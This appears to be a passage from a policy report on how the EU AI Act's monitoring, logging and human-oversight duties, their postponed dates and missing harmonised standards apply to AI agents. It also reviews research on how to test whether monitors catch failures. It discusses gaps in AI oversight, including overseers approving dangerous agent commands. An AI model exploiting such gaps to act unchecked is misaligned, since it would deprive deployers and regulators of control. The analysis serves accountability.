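| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer monitors its operation and keeps its logs |
| 72 | Provider | The provider collects and analyses data on performance after release |

Article 72, the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers to monitor their systems in proportion to the technology and its risks. Providers must use the data, which may come from deployers or other sources, to evaluate whether the system still complies.

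None of the five articles requires an OOD detector or sets a maximum miss rate. A provider could have complete logs that nobody reads until months after a failure. A deployer could appoint trained overseers who still approve most dangerous commands, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. Complying with a duty to monitor is therefore not evidence that the monitoring works. The articles can still help produce such evidence, because an investigator would need logs and performance data to count missed failures.

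**Dates.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26:

- to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure
- to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and notes that they do not depend on the completion of technical standards. The amendment does not explicitly postpone Article 72, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 72 may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

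Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date will come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. An agent deployed in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years if its design stayed the same, although agents tend to change often.

The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate a service do not have one. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that a system also counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger health and safety. An agent that prevents hydrogen leaks would qualify on either ground, but one that only schedules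 hydrogen deliveries probably would not.

Some industries will get equivalent rules through their own sector laws. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these will apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation regulators have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write their own rules. For certain other products, including medical devices, the Commission can limit how far Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply where sector law already gives at least the same protection.

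Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on providers' quality management, has appeared so far. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for showing that human oversight or robustness is adequate.

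The amended Act recognises agents as a separate technology in one place, its list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, which puts "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. The code determines which bodies may assess an agent but does not specify how they should test its monitor.

### Whether research supplies the missing tests

Medical devices already face some of these duties. Mirto and colleagues note that EU device law requires surveillance after release, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on planning changes to AI devices in advance. Its guidance on managing such devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft. They conclude that regulators have stated what they expect, but the research that should supply methods for showing that devices meet those expectations remains fragmented.

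Their review of 262 papers supports this. The papers on regulation consist mainly of regulatory analysis and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. An assurance case can cite a monitor's miss rate only after someone has measured it.

The review may exaggerate this pattern. One of its searches, in the IEEE's database, looked for assurance and safety cases, and that database supplied about half of the records. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms and categories may be circular. A single reviewer selected the papers. Nobody assessed the papers' quality, so the review shows what researchers have written about but not how good their evidence is.

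The review also includes three case studies, in medical care, industrial operations and transport. They combine failure mechanisms from published research with invented defects and illustrative thresholds. A deployer could use them to design a test, but they contain no measured rate of missed failures.
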